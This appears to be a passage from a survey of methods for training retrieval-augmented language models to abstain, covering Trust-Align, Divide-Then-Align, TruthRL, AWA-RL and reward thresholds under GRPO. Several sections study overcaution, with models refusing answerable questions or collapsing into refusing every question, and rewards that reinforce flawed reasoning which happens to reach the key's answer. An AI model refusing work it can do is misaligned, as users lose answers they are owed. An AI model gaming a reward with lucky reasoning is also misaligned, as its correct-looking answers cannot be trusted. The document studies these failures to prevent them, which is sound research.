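| | Attempt rate | Correct abstention rate | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 95.3% | 20.4% | 58.5 |
| Prompt with an instruction to refuse | 2.1% | 99.7% | 39.4 |
| FRONT | 99.8% | 2.4% | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses only | 80.2% | 51.2% | 66.5 |
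| Trust-Align | 68.2% | 64.8% | 69.2 |
| GPT-4, with an instruction to refuse | 95.6% | 29.0% | 69.7 |

Before preference training, Llama 3 refused nearly everything when given the instruction to refuse. After training, with the same instruction, it attempted about two thirds of the answerable questions and refused about two thirds of the unanswerable ones. On QAMPARI it refused more, with an attempt rate of 49.8% and a correct abstention rate of 89.1%. Across nine models and three datasets, Trust-Align had a better trust score than the competing methods in 26 of 27 comparisons. Because the trust score is an average, a model can score well while abstaining poorly. On ASQA, GPT-4 scored almost the same as Trust-Align, although it answered 71% of the unanswerable questions.

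Trust-Align scored higher than the baselines on answer correctness for all nine models on QAMPARI, but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA. On ASQA, Llama 3 scored 53.9 with Trust-Align and 62.3 with FRONT. Most of this loss comes from refusing answerable questions. When the Trust-Align model did attempt an answerable question, its answers contained about 74% of the supported claims (the reported claim recall divided by the attempt rate). This is the same as for the untrained model with an ordinary prompt and somewhat less than FRONT's 79%.

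It is less clear that the rejected responses helped the model decide when to abstain. Preference training did better than fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone on trust score in 26 of 27 comparisons and on citations in 25, but on refusal score in only 17. For Llama 3 on ASQA, the refusal score was slightly lower with preference training (65.5 against 66.1). Including training examples that the model should refuse clearly does matter. When Song and colleagues removed all the unanswerable questions from the training data, both models they tried, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered every question in the ASQA test.

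In *DeclineCraft*, an independent test that accepts answers from memory, Trust-Align raised correct abstention but lowered the attempt rate.

### DTA: abstain only if memory fails too

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Divide-Then-Align* that the documents-only rule makes a model refuse questions it can answer from memory. They divide questions into four "quadrants" by whether the model can recall the answer and whether the retrieved documents contain it. They argue that the model should abstain only when both sources fail.

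To test recall, they ask the model each question ten times without documents. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all ten responses contain the known answer. GPT-4o judges whether the documents contain or directly imply the known answer. On 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human label 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a simple text match.

The table shows the railway question in all four quadrants. The documents are either the full context, which gives the closing year as 2001, or the distractors.

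| Model recalls 2001? | Documents give 2001? | DTA prefers | DTA rejects | Trust-Align prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | "2001" | "I don't know" | "2001", with a citation |
| yes | no | "2001" | "I don't know"; a wrong year given with the distractors | a refusal |
| no | yes | "2001" | "I don't know"; a wrong year given with or without the documents | "2001", with a citation |
| no | no | "I don't know" | a wrong year given with or without the distractors; "2001" | a refusal |

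The two systems differ only when the year is in the model's memory but not in the documents. When neither source has the answer, DTA rejects even the correct year, because Sun and colleagues don't want to reward a lucky guess. Their threshold is strict, however, so the answer may often have been in the model's memory, and training then teaches the model to withhold an answer it could have given.

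DTA's targets also depend on the model. If Llama 2 13B recalls the closing year and Llama 2 7B doesn't, then given the same question and distractors, the 13B model should answer and the 7B model should abstain. Each model therefore needs its own labels, and further training on new facts could make those labels wrong. Trust-Align's preferred responses depend only on the documents, so Song and colleagues could use one set of pairs to train all their models.

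The training objective has three parts:

L = L_DPO + L_SFT + 0.5 L_class.

L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response. Sun and colleagues added it because DPO tended to make the rejected responses less probable without making the preferred ones more probable, as in the last row of the invented example. L_class trains the model to predict the quadrant.

### What DTA changed

Sun and colleagues started from models that others had already trained to cope with noisy documents, including Yoran and colleagues' RetRobust. They tested on 3,000 questions sampled from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, with three retrieved passages per question. In the table for Llama 2 7B, a question counts as answerable if either the documents or the model's memory contains the answer. "Overall" is the share of all questions on which the model answered correctly or rightly abstained.

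| Llama 2 7B | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstention rate | Abstention precision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DTA | 70.2% | 0% | – | 46.2% |
| DTA | 63.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Without the DPO loss | 38.8% | 78.6% | 43.1% | 52.4% |
| Without the supervised loss | 54.6% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 37.1% |
| Without the "neither source" examples | 73.3% | 0% | – | 48.2% |
| Without wrong answers among the rejected responses | 68.5% | 38.5% | 80.6% | 58.2% |
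| Abstain whenever the documents lack the answer | 49.4% | 77.3% | 54.7% | 58.9% |
| Abstain whenever memory lacks the answer | 32.6% | 71.1% | 49.0% | 45.8% |

DTA taught the model to abstain on 65% of the questions that neither source could answer, but its rate of correct answers fell by 6.5 points. By these figures, it also abstained on about 21% of the answerable questions. Most of those abstentions probably replaced wrong answers, since the loss of correct ones was much smaller. The overall score rose from 51.6% to 64.8% for Llama 2 13B and from 46.1% to 65.5% for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B also gave more correct answers than before.

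The ablations support using both losses. Without the supervised loss, the model almost never abstained, which is consistent with DPO lowering a wrong answer's probability without making abstention more likely. Without DPO, the model abstained far too often. Preference pairs may help more here than in Trust-Align because so many of DTA's preferred responses are abstentions. In several tuning runs, the "neither source" examples made up 70% of the training data. Supervised training on such a mixture strongly biases the model toward abstaining, and pairs that reject "I don't know" can counteract that bias.

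The classification loss hardly mattered. Removing it lowered the overall score by one point.

### Comparing the two rules on the same data

The most direct comparison is between DTA and the version trained to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer. Sun and colleagues changed only the training targets and kept the other settings the same. On questions where the answer was only in the model's memory, correct answers fell from 68.9% with DTA to 43.4%. This drop is mostly what the documents-only rule is meant to produce, although the model still broke the rule on more than two fifths of these questions.

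This version looks worse on the overall score partly because it follows a different rule. Under DTA's definitions, abstaining when the model remembers the answer is a mistake, but Song and colleagues would count it as correct. The results on questions where only the documents had the answer are more informative, since both rules require an answer there. Correct answers on those questions fell from 52.8% to 41.7%, so the documents-only targets seem to have made the model too cautious in general. But this was one training run on one model, and Sun and colleagues didn't tune the settings for the alternative rule.

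DTA also loses remembered answers. It got 68.9% of the memory-only questions right, compared with 76.3% for the model it started from and 85.8% for the original Llama 2 7B. Training on the disputed quadrant limits this loss. When Sun and colleagues left out that quadrant's examples, DTA's accuracy on the memory-only questions fell to 47.9%.

### The case for each rule

The main argument for the documents-only rule is that users can't check an answer from the model's memory against the documents. Suppose two models receive only the distractors, and one correctly answers 2001 from memory while the other confidently answers 1997. The user can't tell from the documents which is right. In training, DTA labels these cases differently by comparing the responses with an answer key, but there is no answer key when someone uses the system.

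Memory can also be out of date. The railway board's closing date won't change, but a company's refund policy might. DTA's recall test checks whether the model can produce the dataset's answer from memory, but not whether that answer is still true.

Song and colleagues offer some evidence that documents-only training reduces errors from memory. On QAMPARI, 27.8% of the wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.7% of those from GPT-4 didn't appear anywhere in the documents, compared with 4.4% for Llama 3 8B after Trust-Align. But most wrong answers did appear in the documents, even for the two models without this training. Perhaps the models picked the wrong name from a passage, which is a kind of error that forbidding the use of memory won't prevent.

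The argument for letting a model answer from memory is that a refusal withholds an answer the model knows. In Sun and colleagues' full test sets, memory was the only source of the answer for 7% of questions with Llama 2 7B and 13% with Llama 2 13B. The share also varied with the questions, from 1% for the 7B model on Natural Questions to 18% for the 13B model on TriviaQA. These shares are probably too low because the recall test was strict, and a model that knows more would lose more answers by refusing.

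Memory might also help a model resist false documents. A model that strictly followed a documents-only rule would accept a planted answer if the passage supported it. Sun and colleagues trained DTA on ConFiQA, a dataset that includes passages with planted false statements, and treated these passages as lacking the answer. The share of questions on which the model answered correctly or rightly abstained rose from 43.5% to 81.2%. However, the training and test passages came from the same dataset, so the model may have learned to recognize how the dataset's editors alter passages instead of checking the content against memory.

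The two teams disagree less than their rules suggest. Song and colleagues acknowledge that many applications are meant to use the model's own knowledge, but limit their study to tasks where every claim must come from the documents. Sun and colleagues want a general question-answering system to use both sources. *ERA* (2026), which also uses DPO, takes a position between them and aims to make the model abstain when its knowledge is insufficient or contradicts reliable evidence. It gives extra weight to training pairs where memory and retrieval conflict and the retrieval is fairly certain, which usually pushes the model towards the documents.

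### Was the RBA comparison fair to DTA?

Li and colleagues trained a version of DTA on Qwen3-8B as a baseline for RBA. It answered 100% of the questions whose supporting documents they had removed, and only 33.74% correctly when the documents were present. They conclude that training on DTA's preferences did not teach the model to abstain or to read accurately in this setting.

Li and colleagues' test counts any answer without support as a failure, even a correct answer from memory. That is fair for their purpose, which was to test whether a model follows the documents-only rule, but not for judging DTA, which deliberately trains the model to give correct answers from memory. Their results also don't separate correct unsupported answers from wrong ones, so readers can't tell how often the baseline broke its own rule.

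But the different rules can't plausibly explain a rate of 100%, so the baseline must have failed by DTA's standard too. For every unsupported answer to be legitimate under DTA, the model would have to remember the answers to all 863 test questions. On MuSiQue it answered only 12.34% correctly even with the supporting documents. Exact-match scoring may understate its accuracy, but a model that did so poorly with the evidence can hardly have known every answer without it.

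Li and colleagues' test doesn't show whether DTA itself failed or only the version they tested. Sun and colleagues trained and tested their own DTA model on HotpotQA, one of the four datasets in Li and colleagues' test, and it abstained on 71.5% of the questions that neither source could answer. In their ablations, the model almost never abstained when they left out either the supervised loss or the "neither source" examples. Li and colleagues' main text describes their baseline too briefly to rule out either omission, so their test is weak evidence against letting a model use its memory.

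A fairer comparison would first test each model on the questions without documents, to find out which ones it can answer from memory. It would then remove the supporting evidence from the documents and measure how often the model abstains on questions it can't answer from memory, and how often it correctly answers those it can. DTA should do well on both measures. RBA should abstain in both cases, which would show how many correct answers its rule prevents.

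### Choosing a rule for a given use

For some uses, the purpose of the system determines whether the model may answer from memory when documents are missing. If a bank's assistant has to answer from the bank's current terms, an answer from memory isn't acceptable, even if it's usually right. The same is true of a legal search tool whose users need to cite the source. But in a trivia game, it would be odd to withhold a correct answer because the search didn't find a page that supports it.

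In less clear cases, developers could measure how reliable the model's memory is on their own questions. They would collect real questions for which the search found no support, let the model answer when it seems able to, and check the answers. If abstaining has a value of zero, a correct answer has a value v and a wrong one does harm h, answering from memory is worthwhile when the chance p of being right satisfies

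p v > (1 − p) h, or p > h / (h + v).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model's answers from memory must be right more than 80% of the time to do more good than harm. This accuracy must be measured on the answers the system gives without supporting documents. Accuracy on DTA's "remembered" questions would overstate it, because checking against the answer key has already removed the false memories.

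A system could also give the remembered answer but label it as unsupported. The *DisentQA* models that gave separate answers from the passage and from memory show one way to do this. Users could then decide whether to rely on the remembered answer. This might reduce the harm of a wrong answer, but only if users pay attention to the label.

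## Rewards that give credit for not answering

Reinforcement learning can build the trade-off between correct and wrong answers into training. The reward function assigns scores to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These scores determine the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. They compare a model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should never leave a blank, because even a wild guess might score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark models this way. Retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because when the search finds nothing useful, only a guess can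 earn the point.

To see how other rewards change this, suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer costs c. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. That is more than a when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold above which answering pays.

| Reward scheme | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Threshold |
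|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Binary reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Small credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| Three-level reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Heavy penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes t the threshold in the formula. The last row is their scheme with t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

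Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. The three-level reward of 1, 0 and −1 is therefore equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0. This matters when comparing papers, because an abstention reward of 0 on the first scale is more generous than 0.4 on the second.

The threshold determines which behaviour would earn the most reward, but training may not find that behaviour. The model must also be able to estimate roughly how likely its answer is to be right.

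### How GRPO compares responses

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training question, the model writes a group of responses, and the reward function scores each one. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for response i from its reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a response's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

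In this example, a model answers the railway question eight times with poor documents and eight times with better ones, under the three-level reward.

| | Reward | Poor documents: responses | Advantage | Better documents: responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +1.98 | 4 | +0.90 |
| Abstained | 0 | 3 | +0.54 | 2 | −0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | 4 | −0.90 | 2 | −1.51 |

An abstention earns a reward of 0. With poor documents, the average reward is −0.375, so abstention becomes more probable. With better documents, the average is +0.25, so abstention becomes less probable. Abstention becomes more probable whenever the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, which is the 50% threshold again. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also shows this from the counts in a group.

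Under the binary reward, the three abstentions in the first group would have the same advantage as the four wrong answers, −0.38. If the group had no correct answer, all eight responses would earn −1 and have an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from that question about guessing.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with GRPO and the three-level reward. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The prompt allowed the model to use the pages or its own knowledge and to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

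One baseline, R-Tuning, is supervised. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question from the untrained model, and if none was correct, they made "I don't know" the target. Another, RLKF, uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores refusals higher on questions outside the language model's knowledge. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieval.

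| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 18.9 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL (three-level reward) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Compared with the prompt alone, TruthRL more than halved wrong answers and raised accuracy by 7.8 points. The credit for abstaining can't explain the higher accuracy, because the binary reward raised it even more. TruthRL's rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than with the binary reward, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. TruthRL is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

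The trade-off was less favourable on MuSiQue, whose multi-hop questions are harder. The same model answered 15.0% correctly and 15.9% wrongly, and abstained on the rest, while the binary version answered 26.1% correctly and 73.7% wrongly. TruthRL avoided most of the errors but lost over 40% of the correct answers. Its correct-minus-wrong score was −0.9, slightly worse than the zero it would have scored by always abstaining.

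Wei and colleagues also looked at CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them, compared with 24.0% of the whole test, so its abstentions were concentrated on hard questions. But they didn't separate the results by whether the documents contained the answer, so they don't report a correct abstention rate.

Abstention is penalised only when correct answers in the group outnumber wrong ones. The paper describes it as penalised in any group that includes a correct response, but in the worked example, abstaining gained in the first group despite the one correct answer.

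### Adding more information to the reward

Wei and colleagues tried making the reward depend on whether the untrained model could answer the question. If it had failed in all 256 attempts, abstaining earned 1 and any other response earned −1. Adding this rule to the binary reward raised the correct-minus-wrong score on CRAG from 20.8 to 27.4, but adding it to the three-level reward lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7.

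They suggest that the labels become outdated as the model learns. If the model learns during training to find an answer in the documents, it would still lose a point for giving it. DTA's preference pairs have a similar weakness, since even a correct answer is marked as rejected if the model had failed the recall test. GRPO avoids this problem because it samples each group from the current model.

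Scoring the reasoning didn't improve the correct-minus-wrong score either. A judge rated whether the model's reasoning gave precise and relevant information, and the researchers tried three ways of combining this rating with the three-level reward. These scored 35.6, 36.1 and 37.0, against 37.2 without the rating. Adding the rating to the reward raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1, but the other two combinations lowered it.

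TruthRL also did much better than preference training on the same model. Ordinary DPO scored 6.8 on CRAG. Repeating DPO with fresh responses raised the score to 28.0 in the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth. This comparison probably understates what preference training can do, because the DPO objective had no supervised term. The resulting model abstained on only 5.8% of questions, and Sun and colleagues' DTA model also almost never abstained when they removed the supervised term.

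### The abstention reward as a dial

Raising the abstention reward should make a model abstain more often, because it raises the confidence threshold for answering. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Abstentions on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Correct answers also fell, from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%.

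They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best because it gave the highest correct-minus-wrong score. But that score is the average three-level reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a correct one did good, an abstention reward of 0.5 would have been the best of the three.

The dial can also be very sensitive. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical exam questions without documents. This is how often the models chose "I don't know", on a test of about 100 questions:

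| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The threshold formula may explain why Granite's abstentions jumped. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. If its confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers, it would have been about 47% confident in all of them. It would then maximize its expected reward by answering every question at a threshold of 37.5% and abstaining on every question at 50%. Qwen's initial accuracy was 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and its abstention rate rose more gradually. A developer who sets the reward without checking the model's accuracy could therefore get a model that answers almost nothing.

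A reward for abstaining can also have no effect if the model never abstains during training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time when given the option. Jha and colleagues found that the rate was 0% after reinforcement learning alone, because almost no group contained an abstention to reward. When they first fine-tuned the model on data in which 30% of the targets were "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems after reinforcement learning.

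### Collapse into constant refusal

Fixed abstention rewards sometimes make a model refuse everything. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the same values TruthRL uses, caused too many abstentions early in training and then an irreversible collapse.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Answer or to Abstain* that a still smaller incentive caused collapse. They trained Qwen2.5 7B as a search agent, which writes its own search queries and can search several times before answering. Such agents need an incentive to abstain because, according to *BAPO* (2026), reinforcement learning makes them more accurate, but they almost never say they don't know.

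In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the standard model, which they call training from scratch. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. When abstaining also earned 0, the model answered 49.3% of questions correctly and abstained on 1.7%. When abstaining earned 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% and answered none correctly.

This should not happen according to the threshold formula. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward if the chance of being right is above 5%, and the agent had shown that it could learn to answer about half the questions. The likely cause is how GRPO rescales rewards.

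Suppose a group of 16 has 12 wrong answers and four abstentions. The rewards differ by only 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstentions an advantage of +1.73. An abstention reward of 0.5 would give them exactly the same advantage. Now replace one wrong answer with a correct one. The abstentions become worse than average, but their advantage is only −0.10. Groups with no correct answer therefore push the model strongly towards abstaining, while groups with a correct answer barely push it away. A model that is new to searching will produce many groups with no correct answer. (These calculations leave out a separate reward for citations.)

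Once all 16 responses are abstentions, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why recovery is difficult even before that point. They describe the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The slopes of the reward and of the penalty for leaving the starting model are

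reward: σ′(v) × [p − (1 − p)c], penalty: σ′(v) × (v − v₀),

where abstaining earns 0, v₀ is the starting value of v, and σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). This shared factor is 0.25 for a model that answers half the time and about 0.01 for one that answers 1% of the time. The penalty should pull the model back towards its original behaviour, but it weakens along with the reward signal as the model stops answering.

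GRPO's rescaling also changes the threshold. If only one response in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, the answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the rewards were. Training then makes answering more likely only if the answer is right more than half the time. For a search agent that had stopped answering, the threshold would therefore be 50%, not the intended 5%.

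In Che and colleagues' theory, collapse happens only if answering every question loses reward on average and the questions share parameters in a way that lets bad results on hard questions discourage answers to easy ones. They prove this for a simplified model, and some of its assumptions do not hold for an ordinary language model. But in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took at most ten updates for the reward to make the model stop answering questions it could still solve.

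TruthRL shows that low starting accuracy does not always lead to collapse. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B without retrieval answered 30.6% of CRAG questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly. After TruthRL training, it abstained on about two thirds of the questions but still answered 24.9% correctly.

When Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's language-model judge with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none right. This may have been because the checker rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a model is right 60% of the time but the checker recognises only half of its correct answers, only 30% of its answers are rewarded as correct. With a threshold of 50%, the model would then earn more reward on average by abstaining.

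### Starting with supervised training

The search agent did not collapse when Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, GPT-oss-120b. Fine-tuning alone gave it an accuracy of 53.0%, so groups without a correct answer were probably less common when reinforcement learning began. Raising the fixed abstention reward from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the abstention rate from 23.9% to 44.1% and gradually lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 42.6%.

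Zhang and colleagues also tested an alternative that keeps the binary reward and mixes unanswerable questions into the reinforcement-learning data. The effect depended heavily on how the agent started.

| Share of unanswerable questions | From scratch: correct / abstained | After supervised start: correct / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% / 0.5% | 54.4% / 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% / 6.0% | 54.5% / 0.1% |
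| 20% | 42.5% / 29.3% | 55.1% / 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% / 52.2% | 55.7% / 1.8% |

With 30% unanswerable questions, the agent trained from scratch abstained on more than half of the test questions, while the agent first trained on supervised examples almost never abstained. Perhaps those examples, all successful searches, made abstentions too rare for GRPO to sample and reward. When refusals instead made up 10% to 30% of the supervised data, abstention rates were 10.7% to 13.1% and did not rise steadily with the share of refusals.

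*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper change in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered questions about dates and periods from a supplied text. The reward credited an abstention only if the question was unanswerable. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model abstained on 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions and 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones. When 50% were unanswerable, it abstained on all 2,866 test questions, because it had learned the simplest behaviour that was often rewarded.

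### AWA-RL: a different reward for each question

Abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), Zhang and colleagues' own method, gives more credit for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong. They first train an agent without any reward for abstaining and measure how often it answers each training question correctly. If this success rate is p, the basic abstention reward is

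1 − p^γ,

with p raised to 0.05 if it is lower. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. A smaller γ makes the reward for abstaining smaller, so the model should answer more.

The reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate on the question. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so answering earns p on average. When p is 30%, answering earns 0.30 on average, while abstaining earns 0.70 if γ is 1 and 0.21 if γ is 0.2. The model should therefore abstain with the first setting and answer with the second. Answering earns more on average than abstaining when p is above 50% for γ = 1, or above about 25% for γ = 0.2.

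A fixed reward of 0.25 for abstaining would set nearly the same threshold as γ = 0.2, but with weaker incentives to answer above it and abstain below it. AWA-RL gives only 0.02 for abstaining on a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, and 0.45 on one that it gets right 5% of the time. This widens the difference in expected reward between the better choice and the worse one, as long as the model's success rates haven't changed much since they were measured.

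AWA-RL also adjusts the abstention reward when a training batch has too many or too few abstentions. The expected abstention rate is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch. Suppose this is 25%, but the agent abstains on 50% of the questions. The correction lowers the abstention reward for the example question from 0.21 to −0.19. Abstaining now earns less than a wrong answer, so the agent has a temporary incentive to guess. If the agent abstained on only 12.5%, the reward would rise to 0.61. AWA-RL smooths these corrections over time so that random variation between batches doesn't change the reward too much.

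The correction should prevent constant refusal, and abstention rates did settle within 20 to 30 updates. But this stability is partly by design, because the correction pushes the overall rate towards a target. Judging whether the agent abstains on the right questions requires looking at the balance of correct and wrong answers.

### Does AWA-RL beat a fixed reward?

The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue for agents that began with supervised training. RA-F1, the paper's main score, is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy, where accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

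| Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 0.556 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 0.553 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 0.561 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 0.550 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 0.585 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% | 0.568 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 0.561 |

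The best AWA-RL agent scored 0.029 higher on RA-F1 than the agent with no abstention reward, which scored 0.556. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 2.9%, and its introduction gives it as 5.2%, relative to the lower score. The best AWA-RL agent scored 0.024 higher than the best agent trained with a fixed abstention reward, which was set to 0.4. These comparisons use the best of several settings for each method, on one model, so a small part of the difference could be luck.

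AWA-RL has its clearest advantage over the fixed reward of 0.2. With γ = 0.2, it gave 4.1 points more correct answers and only 0.6 points more wrong ones. The advantage nearly disappears when the agents abstain more. With γ = 0.5, for example, AWA-RL gave 1.5 points more correct answers than the fixed reward of 0.4, but also 1.7 points more wrong ones.

The comparison also depends on the choice of score. At these values, RA-F1 gives avoiding a wrong answer about two fifths of the weight of giving a correct one. If the two are weighted equally, the fixed reward of 0.4 scores 27.6 and AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 scores 25.0, while AWA-RL with γ = 1 and the fixed reward of 0.6 are almost tied at 29.9 and 29.7.

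AWA-RL is more clearly useful without the supervised start, where even the smallest fixed reward caused collapse. With γ = 0.2, the agent answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%. Its RA-F1 was 0.515, compared with 0.496 with no abstention reward. However, γ = 1 reduced accuracy to 32.2%, and even precision fell slightly. Perhaps the agent abstained so much early in training that it had fewer chances to learn how to search.

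Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, adjusts the incentive for each question without measuring success rates beforehand. It uses the three-level reward, then adds 1 − 2q to the advantage of each abstention, where q is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. In the railway example, this raises each abstention's advantage from 0.54 to 1.14 with poor documents and lowers it from −0.30 to −0.63 with better ones. The adjustment always has the same sign as the original advantage, so it strengthens the incentive without moving the 50% threshold. After a single training run, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the plain three-level reward on only 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench.

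### Correct answers without support

All these rewards compare the answer with an answer key, not with the documents. In the railway example with poor documents, the response that recalls 2001 from memory has the highest advantage in the group. TruthRL's prompt explicitly allows answering from memory. Under Li and colleagues' documents-only rule, answering from memory is a mistake, and the reward would train the model to make it.

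An example from Wei and colleagues shows a worse kind of unsupported answer. A model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. According to its reasoning, the documents mention four Grammys without giving the categories, and a nomination for Album of the Year without giving the result. It answered zero on the grounds that there was no evidence of a win. Zero is correct, and the judge marked it correct. But Qwen3 32B reasoned the same way when it denied that copper horse armor exists. A reward for correct answers will reinforce this reasoning whenever it happens to give the right result.

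AWA-RL partly addresses this with a separate reward for citations. A judge scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed for the answer, and the agent loses credit for irrelevant citations. The combined advantage gives citation coverage a weight of 3 and the outcome a weight of 2. An agent that answers from memory can still earn the outcome reward, but it should score lower on coverage than one that found the evidence.

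Other rewards, such as Rajapakse and de Rijke's, depend directly on whether the evidence is there. *GRACE* (2026) rewards the model for judging whether its evidence is sufficient.

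## Training the model to state whether its evidence is sufficient

An answer key can't show whether the documents support an answer, so some researchers train the model to state separately whether its evidence is sufficient. This statement has its own label and sometimes its own reward.

### The case for a separate judgement

A model might answer "2001" when given the half-complete railway context, which lacks the closing date. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model detected the gap. If the model must also label the context sufficient or insufficient, a developer can check that label against the documents without knowing when the board closed. The model also assigns the label a probability, so an operator can set a higher threshold for showing an answer without retraining the model.

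Telling a model to abstain doesn't reliably make it judge whether its evidence is sufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports that 12 models given this instruction still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions for which the evidence was insufficient.

The right label for the declaration depends on whether a model's memorized knowledge should count toward sufficiency. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) counts it, because it measures sufficiency by how often a particular model answers correctly with the evidence it has. The half-complete railway context would then be sufficient only for a model that has memorized the closing year. *GRACE* bases its label on the documents alone, so the label is the same for every model.

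### Self-RAG's reflection tokens

The idea of training a retrieval-augmented model to write such judgements goes back to *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023). *Self-RAG* added "reflection tokens" to the vocabulary of Llama 2 models, which then wrote these tokens between their sentences.

| Token | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | whether to fetch passages | yes, no, keep using the current passage |
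| Relevance | whether a passage has useful information for the request | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | whether the passage backs the sentence just written | fully, partially, not at all (or contradicts it) |
| Usefulness | whether the response is helpful, regardless of whether it is true | 1 to 5 |

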